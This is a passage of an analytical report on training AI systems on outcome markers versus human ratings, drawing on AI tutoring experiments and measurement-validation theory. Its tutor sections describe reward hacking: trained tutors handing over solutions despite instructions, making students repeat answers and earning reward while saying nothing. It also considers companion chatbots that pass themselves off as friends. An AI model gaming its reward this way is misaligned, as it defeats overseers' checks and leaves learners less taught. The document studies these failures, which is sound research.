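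Waiting longer is a good defence against anything that fades or takes continued effort to keep up. Crammed answers are forgotten within a few weeks, and a human flatterer may get tired of flattering. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes a model by Harris and colleagues in which real improvement carries over from one round of assessment to the next, but gaming has to be redone each time. If a pupil needs six hours to learn a topic and two hours to cheat on each test of it, cheating is quicker for one or two tests. By the tenth, she has spent 20 hours cheating, compared with six hours of learning plus any revision she needed. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) extends this idea to an infinite series of assessments. Among the policies in its simulations that chose at random between gaming and improving,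 the best had zero probability of gaming.

But these models describe people, who have to repeat the effort each time they game a marker. Software can keep gaming one without new effort. A script that sends a friendly message every morning takes no more work in its third year than in its first week, and a trick a chatbot learned in training stays until someone trains it out. So a longer wait weeds out human counterfeits better than automated ones.

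Waiting longer to measure a marker helps with neglect only if the neglected thing eventually affects the marker, as it did when calculus students reached their engineering courses. Waiting worsens selection bias because unhappy people have more time to leave. It also gives a system more conversations in which to influence how someone remembers her old life. And developers discover successful tricks later, since a developer who measures outcomes after three months finds out at least three months late.

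### When honesty is the cheapest way

Gaming isn't inevitable, though. If faking a marker takes more effort than earning it, even someone who cares only about the score will earn it. Kleinberg and Raghavan work out when this happens, using a student who wants the best possible grade from a limited number of hours. She can study, which raises both her test mark and her homework mark. She can also cheat on the test or copy the homework, each of which raises only one mark. The teacher sees only the marks. Write s for the marks that an hour of studying adds and c for the marks that an hour of cheating or copying adds, with T for the test and H for homework. Some way of weighting the two marks will get her to spend all her time studying if

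$$\frac{s_T}{c_T} + \frac{s_H}{c_H} \ge 1$$

The left-hand side is the number of hours of cheating and copying she would need to replace one hour of study. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 marks to each piece of work, while an hour of cheating adds 3 to one and an hour of copying adds 3 to the other. Cheating or copying raises either mark alone faster than studying does. But replacing an hour of study takes 40 minutes of cheating plus 40 minutes of copying, so when both marks count equally she does better to study. In the simplest version, where each hour adds as much as the last, she does best to study if the test counts for between a third and two thirds of the grade, and to cheat if it counts for the whole grade.

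If an hour of cheating adds 5 marks instead of 3, a student can replace an hour of study, worth 4 marks, with 48 minutes of cheating. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that no grading scheme will then get her to study at all, so long as higher marks never lower her grade. This is partly because the model's student has no conscience and no interest in the subject. Real pupils often have both, so the result probably overstates how much they would cheat, though it may describe an optimizer rather well.

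It helps to combine markers that one honest activity raises together but that take separate tricks to fake. A pupil who understands the seasons can answer a delayed test, work out where to put a solar panel and correct a wrong explanation. Memorizing answers to fifty unpredictable questions would take longer than understanding the subject. Honest improvement also has to be achievable. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people facing a pass mark. They improve when improvement is easy enough and manipulate when it is too hard, and those just short of the mark tend to take the low-effort gamble. Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, high stakes, and the inflation of test scores*, likewise recommends setting targets that schools can attain.

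This works better for knowledge than for friendship, because anyone who can fake their way through a broad enough test of a subject more or less knows it, while a person could fake thirty years of kindness and still not be a friend. The effort needed to fake a marker can also change after the developers have chosen it. If the two marks in the student example stood for messages and visits, and an assistant made faked messages twenty times quicker to produce, the sum would drop from 1.33 to 0.7. Honesty would then no longer be the better strategy, even though faking a visit would take as much effort as ever.

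The argument also assumes that there is an honest way to earn the reward. A tutor can raise test scores by teaching. A companion chatbot that is rewarded when its user has a good friend can help her find one, but this is slow and may fail. If the chatbot itself can count as the friend, it can earn the reward more quickly, but that friendship is counterfeit if Tiberius is right that chatbots cannot care.

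Markers that are hard to fake also miss many genuine cases. Suppose a developer counts only help that took real sacrifice, such as months of nursing, and half of the genuine friendships and 2 per cent of the counterfeits pass this test. In the original 1,000 cases, 98 per cent of the passes would be genuine. If counterfeits grew to 700 of the 1,000, 91 per cent would still be genuine, provided the counterfeiters didn't adapt. But half of the genuine friendships would fail the test, most of them only because nobody had been ill.

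## What AI tutors do when rewarded for measured learning

Outcomes have a better chance of replacing ratings in tutoring than almost anywhere else, because knowledge is harder to fake on a good test than friendship is in a record. Researchers at ETH Zurich have trained AI tutors on measured learning in two experiments. In both, the student was another AI model that took its test as soon as the lesson ended, so the researchers could run thousands of lessons without waiting for results. But the tutor could easily earn its reward by telling the student the answer.

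### Rewarding right answers

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small language model to tutor another model, the student, in maths. They chose problems that the student solved between 1 and 60 per cent of the time without help. The two models discussed a problem for up to 16 turns, and then the student tried it again several times with the conversation still in its context. The student's share of right answers was the main part of the tutor's reward.

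A separate model acted as judge. It checked several times whether the tutor had given away the solution and whether it had guided the student as a good teacher would. If any of these checks went against the tutor, it paid a penalty, λ:

$$\text{reward} = \text{solve rate after the lesson} - \lambda J$$

where J is 1 if any check failed and 0 if none did. Suppose that telling the student the answer brings its solve rate to 0.9, and that asking good questions brings it to 0.6. With λ at 0, telling earns more. With λ at 0.5, telling earns only 0.4, so the tutor does better to ask questions.

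The researchers trained tutors with several values of λ and tried them on 500 new problems.

| λ | Rise in the student's solve rate (percentage points) | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, training tripled the share of conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution, despite instructions not to. Sometimes it left the student only a token step, such as adding 2 and 3. With a larger penalty, the tutor generally gave away the solution less often, but the solve rate also rose less. The figures don't change smoothly as the penalty λ increases, and the differences between neighbouring values may well be due to chance.

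Some of the 36 points probably came from copying, because a student that has just read the solution can repeat it, as a pupil can in an exam with the chatbot still open. The stricter tutors' smaller rise therefore doesn't mean that they taught less. The experiment can't show how many points came from copying. It also can't determine the best λ, because λ expresses how many right answers the developers would give up to avoid one bad lesson. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues accept that a proper measure of learning would be a delayed test of whether the student can transfer what it learned.

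### A new problem, with the tutor's words hidden

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, redesigned the test so that copying would no longer pay. Two of them had worked on the earlier experiment. For each problem, the new procedure goes like this:

1. Another model writes a variant that needs the same method but has a different answer. If the lesson is about the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, the variant might ask about 34,034.
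2. Before any lesson, the student tries the variant 16 times. This gives its starting solve rate.
3. The tutor and student discuss the original problem, but not the variant.
4. The program replaces everything the tutor wrote with the word "hidden". The student keeps only what it wrote itself, like a pupil who can take her own notes into the exam but not the teacher's.
5. The student tries the variant another 16 times.

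The variant tests near transfer, as the question about winter in Chile did. The researchers then work out how much of the possible improvement the student made. With p for the solve rate before and after the lesson, the gain is

$$\text{gain} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

Suppose the student gets 4 of its 16 attempts right before the lesson and 7 afterwards. It had 12 wrong answers to correct and corrected 3, so the gain is 0.25. A student that goes from 12 right to 13 also has a gain of 0.25, because it corrected 1 of 4. This stops the tutor from earning more simply because a problem leaves more room for improvement. (If the student does worse after the lesson, the gain is just the drop in its solve rate.)

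The measured gain depends a good deal on the choice of test. With the tutor's words hidden from the student in both tests, the largest tutor that Macina and colleagues trained produced an average gain of 0.29 on the variants and 0.46 on the original problems.

The reward also depends on two pass/fail checks. The tutor must say nothing false, and it must not give away the solution. Failing either check sets the reward to −0.2, however much the student improved, and passing both adds nothing. Another model judges both checks, and it applies the second strictly. A tutor fails if it names the key method before the student has tried anything, or if it includes the key step in a question. Positive gains also count for less if the tutor is long-winded.

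Even this test had loopholes. During development, some tutors told the student the answer and asked it to repeat it, which put the answer in the half of the conversation that the student could keep. Others said nothing of substance and were still rewarded when the student improved on its own. The final checks forbid both tactics.

### Why the tutor kept telling

The researchers retrained their smallest tutor three times, leaving out a different part of the design each time, to find out what each part did. The table's last column shows how often a separate scoring model rated the tutor's reply above a human teacher's reply at the same point in a real lesson.

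| Version | Average gain | Conversations that handed over the solution | Replies preferred to the human teacher's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | +0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the two checks | +0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Without hiding the tutor's words | +0.24 | 13% | 65% |
| Without the new problem | +0.23 | 47% | 56% |

(The 13 per cent is unreliable. More than a quarter of that tutor's turns reached the student empty, and an empty message can't give anything away.)

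All four versions produced almost the same gain, but the tutor gave away the solution about twice as often without the checks. Measured learning alone would have given no reason to prefer one version over another.

The new problem and the hidden words stopped the tutor from gaining anything by giving away the solution. But training doesn't remove a habit just because it's useless. It compares several conversations about the same problem and makes the tutor more likely to repeat those that earned more than average. Suppose the tutor gives away the solution in one conversation, asks questions in another, and earns 0.24 for each. Neither is better than average, so training doesn't change how often the tutor does either. Language models already have a strong tendency to answer, because much of the text they learn from consists of questions followed by answers and because ratings reward immediate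 help, and equal rewards leave that tendency in place. With the checks, giving away the solution earns −0.2 instead. The average falls to 0.02, which puts telling 0.22 below it and asking 0.22 above, so training shifts the tutor towards asking.

The checks may still be needed even though giving away the solution did the simulated student no measurable harm, because the test may be too crude to detect it. The student's gain levelled off at about 0.24 whether it worked out the solution or copied it. Two other tutors gave away the solution in 83 and 93 per cent of conversations and still produced gains of 0.13 and 0.14, so much of the gain probably came from the student's own attempts. In the Turkish school trial, the ordinary chatbot lowered real students' exam scores and the one that gave hints did not, which also supports the checks.

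The checks are closer to ratings than to outcomes. A model does the judging instead of a person, but it judges the conversation rather than what the student can do later. So even with a carefully designed test of learning, the researchers needed something like a rating to discourage the tutor from giving away answers.

The checks didn't eliminate the problem either. The two smallest tutors still gave away the solution in 25 to 31 per cent of conversations, about four times as often as the leading commercial models. The largest did so in 9 per cent, the same as before training. The comparison of the four versions used one size of model and trained each version only once, so a repeat might give somewhat different figures.

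### What the reward added and removed

Apart from what the checks forbade, the reward didn't specify how to teach, so changes in the tutor's methods show which methods the test rewarded. Macina and colleagues used another model to classify their largest tutor's moves in simulated lessons based on real ones. Requests that the student justify an answer rose from 9 to 22 per cent of moves, and guiding questions from 23 to 41 per cent. Explanations fell from 19 to 4 per cent, which is less surprising because a tutor that explains too much fails a check.

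In one lesson, the student had to say which of two sequences was arithmetic. The untrained tutor explained that one sequence kept adding 2 while the other kept multiplying. The trained tutor asked for the key difference between them, and the student explained it. This fits the incentive, since the student could keep only its own words for the test. The tutor had many other ways to avoid telling the student the answer, such as hints or analogies, so the increase in requests for reasons is some evidence that a learning reward can lead a system to teach well without anyone describing good teaching to it.

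After training, the tutor no longer set the student any independent work, which is a good teaching practice. Teachers gradually withdraw their help so that pupils learn to manage without it, and the benefit comes mostly on later problems. Suppose that leaving a pupil to struggle alone lowers her gain on today's problem by 0.05 but raises it by 0.03 on each of the next five, for a net benefit of 0.10. A reward that covers only today's problem counts just the loss of 0.05, so training removes the practice. Checking what the tutor said would not have fixed this, because the cause was the reward's short horizon.

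The tutor also hardly ever offered encouragement, before or after training. A simulated student doesn't need encouragement, but a real pupil who never gets any may stop coming.

On some measures, telling a model what good teaching looks like worked about as well as training it. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the criteria by which a judge would score its lessons, its score for pushing the student to reason rigorously rose from 0.48 to 0.92. The largest trained tutor scored 0.44 without the criteria and 0.67 with them. The trained tutor was much cheaper to run, but a developer who already knows what good teaching involves may do as well by describing it to a model.

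### A student that never forgets

The simulated student was a frozen model, so the lessons didn't change it. It improved only because its input included some of the conversation when it answered. Testing it three weeks later would have given the same result, so the main reason for delaying a test doesn't apply. Macina and colleagues acknowledge that such a student also lacks a human learner's working memory, feelings and childhood misconceptions, and that a tutor may adapt to the quirks of the one model it practises on.

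They chose a student that made real mistakes because a model told to act confused fakes its mistakes and learns unnaturally well. Because it took the first test before the lesson, the tutor also couldn't inflate the gain by making the student do badly at the start.

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated students with real ones by asking models to supply each pupil's next message in online maths lessons between human tutors and middle-school pupils. One set of instructions nearly matched the student's instructions in the first Zurich experiment. When a pupil had made a mistake, models given only instructions and background information made the same mistake 1 to 3 per cent of the time. Models trained on real pupils' messages did so 5 to 8 per cent of the time. Even a model given a summary of what the pupil had done in that lesson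 reached only 19 per cent.

These figures probably make the simulations look worse than they are. A pupil might make a different mistake if she had the same lesson twice, so even a perfect simulation could not score 100 per cent. A tutor can also learn from a simulated student that makes plausible mistakes, even if no particular pupil made them. But the models working from instructions gave right answers too often, so a tutor trained on them may get too little practice with confused students. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that convincing language can hide unrealistic learning, which makes the problem easy to miss when reading the conversations.

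Training a simulator on records of real people helps it imitate them. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built simulators of individual chess players, language learners and maths students. The chess simulators matched the player's actual move 51 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for GPT-5.4 in the same role. After reading a tutor's advice, they switched to the recommended move 91 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for GPT-5.4.

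The second figure is harder to interpret. The real chess players never saw the advice, which a model wrote afterwards, so nobody knows how often they would have taken it. If the true rate is 60 per cent, the simulator that scores 91 is the less realistic of the two. A tutor trained on it could learn that explaining something once is enough.

Yang and colleagues then trained a chess tutor, rewarding it when its advice led a simulated player to a better move. Competitive players judged 90 per cent of its replies free of misleading errors, compared with 72 per cent for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student and 76 per cent for one without this training. The first tutor was also rewarded for describing the board correctly and for its teaching style, while the others weren't, so we can't attribute its whole advantage to the simulated player. The final evaluation relied on ratings and didn't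 test whether anyone played better chess after the advice. It also didn't examine how students retain and forget what they learn, which the researchers leave to future work.

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) found that studies of AI tutors often evaluate the tutor's teaching methods but much less often measure what human students learned. It found especially little evidence on whether students could apply what they learned to new problems or remember it later. The existing human studies show that AI tutors can improve learning, depending on how the tutor teaches and how engaged the learner is.

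### Measuring more than a test score

OpenAI has a broader plan, which would follow real students over time. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes its Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, a set of tools that it developed with the University of Tartu in Estonia and Stanford's SCALE Initiative. One of its stated purposes is to improve models based on the outcomes it measures, so it comes close to the proposal to train on outcomes. It has five parts:

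- instructions that make the model teach in a particular way
- classifiers that find "learning moments" in students' conversations
- graders that score each moment by whether the student achieved their goal and how well the model taught
- graders that track the same student's engagement, persistence and study strategies over time
- standard tests of abilities such as critical thinking, creativity and memory, which students take before, during and after a period of access to ChatGPT

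Schools can add exam results, classroom observations and attendance. The tests and exam results are outcomes as this report uses the term. The graders score conversations, as the checks in the Zurich experiments did, and the same kind of problem could arise if OpenAI trained a model on their scores. For example, a tutor could make students look more persistent by withholding a hint they needed.

OpenAI built the suite after a trial of study mode, a version of ChatGPT instructed to guide students through material instead of simply answering. More than 300 college students prepared for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. Some used one of two versions of study mode in sessions of about 40 minutes, while a control group used ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, without AI summaries.

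In microeconomics, students with study mode scored about 15 per cent higher in relative terms, so if the control group had averaged 60 out of 100, they would have averaged about 69. They also scored higher in neuroscience, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. Technical problems reduced the time some students had with study mode. The analysis included everyone who was offered it, however little they used it. This is the right way to estimate the effect of offering study mode, but it probably understates the effect on students who used it properly.

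The trial has only limited bearing on training for outcomes. People wrote the instructions that make up study mode, so no tutor learned from the exam results. The students took each exam after a single study session, and OpenAI says the important question is whether the gains last.

A larger study in Estonia should provide more evidence on that. It covers nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 and runs for several months, but no learning results seem to have appeared so far. In November 2026 OpenAI published a report on its work with governments, which PyTorchKR's *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026) summarises in Korean. The report contained no measurements of learning, but students in Estonia's national AI programme rated their learning app 3.07 out of 5 on average, from 182 responses. That lukewarm rating doesn't necessarily mean they learned little, since the Harvard students preferred the classes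 in which they learned less. OpenAI says that usage and satisfaction aren't evidence of learning, and advises governments to insist on independent evaluations that a supplier can't refuse.

### Training on real students

Programs have learned from real students' results for decades, but mostly to decide what to teach next rather than what to say. In 1972 the psychologist Richard Atkinson published work on a program that taught German vocabulary. It classed each word as unlearned, temporarily learned or permanently learned, and it was designed to maximize the number of words a student would still know on a delayed test. At each step it chose the word most likely to become permanently learned. It estimated those chances from a model of memory that Atkinson had fitted to students' answers, so it relied on a prediction of the delayed result.

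By the end of 2018, researchers had run about 40 experiments that compared such programs with other ways of ordering lessons. The programs beat every alternative in roughly half of the experiments. They did best with vocabulary and similar tasks, where each item is separate and psychologists have good models of forgetting. When one topic depended on another, as in most of school maths, none clearly beat all the alternatives. Many of the successes were against weak alternatives, such as a random order.

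Bassen, Balaji and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities*, let a program learn directly from students' test results while a course was running. More than 1,000 people took the course, on linear algebra, and the researchers randomly assigned them to the program, a fixed order of activities or a free choice. Everyone took a six-question test at the start. The program picked each student's next activity from a set of 12, or ended the course with a final test. Its total reward for a student simplifies to

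$$1 + (\text{questions newly right}) - 0.2 \times (\text{activities assigned})$$

If a student did five activities and got three more questions right, the tutor's reward was 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. So an activity was worth assigning only if it added at least a fifth of a right answer on average.

Among students who finished, those who used the program learned more than those who followed the fixed order, and did fewer activities. They learned about as much as students who chose their own activities, while doing fewer, and fewer of them dropped out. This is good evidence that a system can learn to teach better from real students' results. This was also a relatively safe setting to try it in, because people had written all 12 activities and the program couldn't add the test answers to them.

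The reward still counted only the questions that a student newly got right and ignored any that they newly got wrong. The researchers did this so that lucky guesses on the first test and slips on the last wouldn't distort the reward. But it also meant that the program received only the usual penalty when an activity confused students about something they already knew.

The final test came at the end of the course, so the program learned from real outcomes but not delayed ones. Nobody seems to have trained a conversational tutor on what real students still know weeks later. *TeachLM* (2025) trained models to imitate real conversations between students and tutors, but its planned next step was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which would again rely on ratings.

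The Zurich experiments suggest why. A typical training run took 10 to 12 hours and used 100 rounds of 256 conversations, each followed by 16 attempts at a test question. With real pupils and a three-week wait in every round, the same run would take nearly six years and 25,600 lessons, and a pupil can't attempt a question 16 times without earlier attempts affecting later ones. Developers could use fewer, larger rounds, but the tutor would learn mostly from lessons given by outdated versions of itself.

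Using real pupils to check what the tutor learned from the simulated student would be much easier. Researchers could randomly assign pupils to the tutor trained with the two checks or the one trained without them, then test everyone three weeks later. They would need about 390 pupils per group to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, by the sample-size formula given earlier. If the tutor that hands over solutions left pupils knowing less, the simulated test missed a real harm. If a precise enough trial found no difference, the checks might be blocking something harmless.

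## Whether markers can replace judgment

A trial like that would set an outcome against a judgment, because the judge disapproves of tutors that hand over solutions and the delayed test might find no harm in it. Someone who thinks outcomes should replace ratings altogether would side with the test. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. People who rate an interaction during or soon after it can be misled about whether it supplied real friendship or knowledge.
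2. Later outcomes are harder to influence than ratings.
3. The markers track the goods, so genuine cases usually show them and counterfeits usually don't.
4. The markers go on tracking the goods when developers train a system to raise them.
5. So developers should take their labels from markers and not from people's judgments.

The Harvard lectures and the flattering chatbots make premise 1 hard to deny, though well-informed raters with no stake in the answer may be misled much less often. Premise 2 holds for a supervised test but not for every questionnaire, since a chatbot can change the newcomer's answers by persuading her that she used to be miserable. Gaming counts against premise 4. Pettit points out that friendship depends partly on what people would do in situations that never arise. This counts against premise 3, because a counterfeit can produce the same outcomes as a friend as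 long as those situations never arise.

The conclusion might also be wrong even if all four premises are true, since markers and judgment together could do better than markers alone. Another objection to premise 3 concerns how anyone could know it's true.

### The validation argument

Suppose developers think that two people who still help each other a year after meeting are probably friends, and want to show that this marker tracks friendship.

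1. They have to compare the marker with cases that they already know to be genuine or counterfeit.
2. They can know this only from another marker or from somebody's judgment.
3. Another marker would need validating in the same way.
4. This can't go on forever, so at some point they must rely on cases that people have simply judged to be friendship.
5. So markers can't replace judgment entirely, because the evidence for them rests on it.

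One might add that a marker can't be more accurate than the judgments used to check it. If true, that would be much more damaging, because the reason for using markers was that judgments are often wrong. Suppose a panel is right about 80 per cent of pairs. A perfect marker would agree with the panel on 80 per cent of pairs, while a marker that matched every panel judgment, including the mistakes, would agree on 100 per cent. A developer who chose the marker that agreed best with the panel would therefore pick the one that repeated its mistakes over the perfect one.

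Developers can reduce this problem by validating markers against better judgments than the ones they hope to replace. A panel could spend days on each pair, interview both people and choose friendships that have lasted thirty years. But a marker that works on those cases may not work on people who met a month ago or on chatbots.

### Doing without a perfect standard

Psychologists faced the same difficulty with tests of traits such as anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, ask how anyone could check whether patients who count the dots in a test figure are showing "compulsive rigidity". The obvious check is a psychiatrist's rating, but the psychiatrist may have rated an easy-going patient as rigid partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter, which may be no better a sample of rigidity than counting dots. If several tests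 and the psychiatrist broadly agree, it is sensible to conclude that they all reflect something in common, and none of them has to be the standard.

In place of a standard, Cronbach and Meehl propose a "nomological network", a set of laws that connect the trait to other traits and to things people can observe. They imagine an anxiety test whose scores correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam, and with how tense their friends think they are. The scores are almost unrelated to social class or career aims, so the test probably doesn't measure academic ambition instead. A marker of friendship should similarly correlate with having friends in common and with noticing the other person's troubles, but not with how many reminders an app sends.

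This removes the need for a list of certified friendships, but people still have to judge what belongs in the network. Cronbach and Meehl say that public validation is impossible unless the users of a test accept substantially the same network. If one psychologist counts only open attacks as aggression and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggression may convince the first that it doesn't. Tiberius disagrees with Weijers and Munn about chatbots in the same way, since a marker that a chatbot passes easily looks faulty to anyone who thinks that friends must care.

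Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice on validating measures, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

### How thermometers got started

Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, has studied how people validated thermometers without already having one they could trust. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture slides on Chang's book of the same name, explains why this was hard. Nobody can observe temperature directly, so people infer it from something visible, such as the height of a mercury column. To do that, they need a rule connecting height with temperature, but they can't test the rule without already knowing the temperature.

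This mattered in practice because thermometers disagreed. They all read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, but when a mercury thermometer read 50, one filled with alcohol read 44 and one filled with water read 26. In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to find out which was right by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating what the temperature should be. Mercury came closest to the calculated temperatures. But the calculation assumed that water always needs the same amount of heat to warm by one degree, which John Dalton later rejected.

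In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without a theory of heat. An object can't have two temperatures at once, so thermometers of the same type must at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test, because when an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5 and one made of ordinary glass read 354. Two air thermometers containing air at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 degrees.

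In *Sensory Measurements*, Barwich and Chang describe how scientists provisionally trusted mercury thermometers and used them to collect a great deal of data. Scientists then adopted gas thermometers and used them to correct the mercury ones. Around 1850 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined absolute temperature, and by that standard gas thermometers were only approximately right. According to NYU, Chang calls this process epistemic iteration and compares it to seeing the scratches on one's glasses while wearing them.

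A measure can become more accurate than the judgments it started from, as the history of measurement shows. People first believed thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot and cold. Now, if lukewarm water feels hot to someone with cold hands, we believe the thermometer. Cronbach and Meehl say much the same of intelligence tests, which psychologists first valued because the scores tended to agree with teachers' opinions. By 1955, if three teachers called a child with an IQ of 135 stupid, psychologists would look for what had misled the teachers. So the validation argument shows that judgment has to come first, but not that it must always override the measure.

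### Whether friendship is regular enough

A marker of friendship can be less precise than a thermometer. *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* distinguishes thermometers, which measure how much hotter one thing is than another, from thermoscopes, which show only which is hotter. Developers need even less information than a thermoscope provides to label a case "genuine" or "counterfeit", because they don't have to rank cases.

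An instrument can correct human judgment only if the thing it measures behaves consistently. Uher (2025), in *Statistics is not measurement*, argues that physical measurement relies on relations that always hold in the same way under specified conditions, such as the one between voltage, current and resistance, whereas the relations psychologists study vary and develop. Uher contrasts the weight of apples, which is a property of the apples, with their price, which changes with supply and tariffs.

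What a favour means between friends seems to depend on custom. Repaying one promptly is polite among some people but crude among Maasai herders who are osotua partners. Ten years of silence may mean that a friendship is over or that both people are busy. Some regularities exist, such as the link between shared friends and mutual friendship, but they have many exceptions. People and AI systems also change what they do when a marker earns them something, whereas air expands the same way whether or not it is in a thermometer.

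Developers could still borrow Regnault's test by splitting a year of messages into odd and even weeks and checking whether the marker gives the same result for both. This would expose a marker that depends on chance, but not one that gives the same wrong result every week because a flatterer is consistent. Even Regnault's test didn't guarantee that different types of thermometer would agree. A thermometer filled with another gas differed from the air thermometer by nearly 3 degrees at around 320 degrees.

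Barwich and Chang are more hopeful about measuring people. The philosopher Eran Tal doubted that wellbeing questionnaires could improve in the way thermometers did, and they reply with the example of smell tests. One widely used American test gives a single score, while a European one separates detecting faint smells, telling smells apart and naming them. After having part of the brain removed, some patients were worse at identifying smells but could detect faint ones as well as before, which gives reason to doubt that one score is enough. If replying promptly and helping in a crisis turned out to vary separately, developers might likewise learn that they had been treating two things as one.

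### What data can't revise

A more serious difference is that temperature isn't defined by what is good for anyone. Physicists could let their instruments and theories change what they meant by it. Lange and Grünbaum (2023), in *Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising*, argue that validation can answer sceptics about wellbeing scales only if researchers are willing to let the data revise their theory of wellbeing. Some philosophers are unwilling to do this because they think only careful reflection, including on imaginary cases, can settle what makes a life go well.

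Suppose a marker predicted health, happiness and long life better than any other, but classified the deceived businessman's flattering neighbours as his friends. Most people would say that the marker measured something useful other than friendship. They would much more readily accept a correction about a particular person, such as evidence from the marker that an abrupt colleague was a better friend than a charming one. So a marker can give people good reason to change their minds about who their friends are, but it is much harder to see how it could give them good reason to drop the view that friends have to care. In *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task*, Cupples (2018) reaches a related conclusion about quality of life, that its meaning, unlike that of temperature, stays open because people can always ask new questions about it.

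Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, find the same weakness in existing wellbeing scales. They accept that researchers can justify a scale by how well it fits everything else they know, but argue that researchers rely too much on correlations, and that nearly everything seems to correlate with wellbeing. One scale might tie wellbeing more closely to money and another to relationships, and both would look plausible. Statistics can't determine which is right, because that depends on what wellbeing is.

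Alexandrova and Haybron's other example is PANAS, a mood questionnaire. Its designers started with a long list of English mood words and used statistics to shorten it to 20. The final list includes "alert" and "attentive" but leaves out joy, sadness and anxiety, which seem far more important to how someone's life is going. Alexandrova and Haybron want researchers to also check "normative validity", meaning whether a measure captures what is important about the thing it measures. A friendship marker built from whatever predicts continued contact could easily fail this check by including the number of messages but omitting concern for the other person.

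The validation argument is weaker for knowledge. A developer can use weather records to check whether July is a winter month in Chile, so whether an answer is right doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the lesson. People still have to judge which questions are worth asking and whether an answer shows understanding.

### Requiring both

If neither source is good enough alone, developers could label a case "genuine" only when the marker and a human judge both pass it. Suppose raters pass 90 per cent of genuine cases and 60 per cent of counterfeits, while the marker passes 80 per cent and 20 per cent. If their errors are independent, the share of counterfeits that pass both is

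$$0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$$

and the share of genuine cases is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. But if whatever fools the marker also fools the raters, every counterfeit that passes the marker passes the raters too, and the combined rate is still 20 per cent. The table applies these rates to the 1,000 cases used earlier, 700 of them genuine. It assumes that errors about genuine cases are independent throughout.

| A case counts as genuine if | Genuine cases passed | Counterfeits passed | Share of passes that are genuine |
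|---|---|---|---|
| Raters pass it | 630 | 180 | 78% |
| The marker passes it | 560 | 60 | 90% |
| Both pass it, with independent errors | 504 | 36 | 93% |
| Both pass it, and whatever fools the marker fools raters | 504 | 60 | 89% |

In the last row, adding raters makes the labels slightly worse than using the marker alone. The raters reject 56 genuine cases that the marker passed and catch no additional counterfeits.

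A veto is worth having only if the judge can notice things the marker misses. A judge who reads a tutor's lesson can see that the tutor gave away the answer, which a test score doesn't record. The language-model judge in the Zurich experiments worked this way. A judge who reads a chatbot's warm messages to the newcomer adds much less to a marker based on how loved she feels, because the same warmth can fool both her and the judge. Training can also make the judge's and the marker's errors overlap more over time, since a system rewarded for passing both checks will favour counterfeits that pass both.

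### Checking the raters

Developers could instead leave the labels to raters and use outcomes to find out how often the raters are wrong. They would follow up only a sample of the cases that raters had passed. If a share m of these later pass the marker, and the marker still passes 80 per cent of genuine cases and 20 per cent of counterfeits, the share g that are genuine is

$$g = \frac{m - 0.2}{0.8 - 0.2}$$

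If 67 per cent of one group of raters' cases pass, about 78 per cent of them are genuine. If 74 per cent of another group's cases pass, 90 per cent of them are genuine, so the developers should prefer the second group. They don't need to know which cases were counterfeit. With 400 follow-ups, the estimate of the genuine share would be accurate to within about 8 percentage points.

This makes premise 4 less important, because no system earns a reward for raising the marker. It also suits friendship, where markers are too unreliable to label single cases but may be good enough to compare groups of raters. The weakness is again shared errors. If every counterfeit that passes the marker also fools the raters, about 70 per cent of the raters' cases will pass. The formula will then give 83 per cent when the true figure is 78, making the raters look better than they are. The marker's rates of 80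 and 20 per cent also have to come from cases that somebody has judged.

### Asking the same person later

A third possibility is to ask the person again after they have seen how things turned out. The later ratings in *RLHS* followed simulated purchases. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this with people's everyday chatbot use. Their browser extension, BITE, looked for conversations on nine topics, including travel, homework and relationships, and prompted users to rate the chatbot's response. When a user later opened an email on the same topic that shared enough words with the conversation, BITE prompted them for a second rating.

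Eight people used it for two weeks. They gave both ratings for 71 conversations, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed for 40 of these conversations, falling in 32. One participant, an estate agent, confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it had been repealed.

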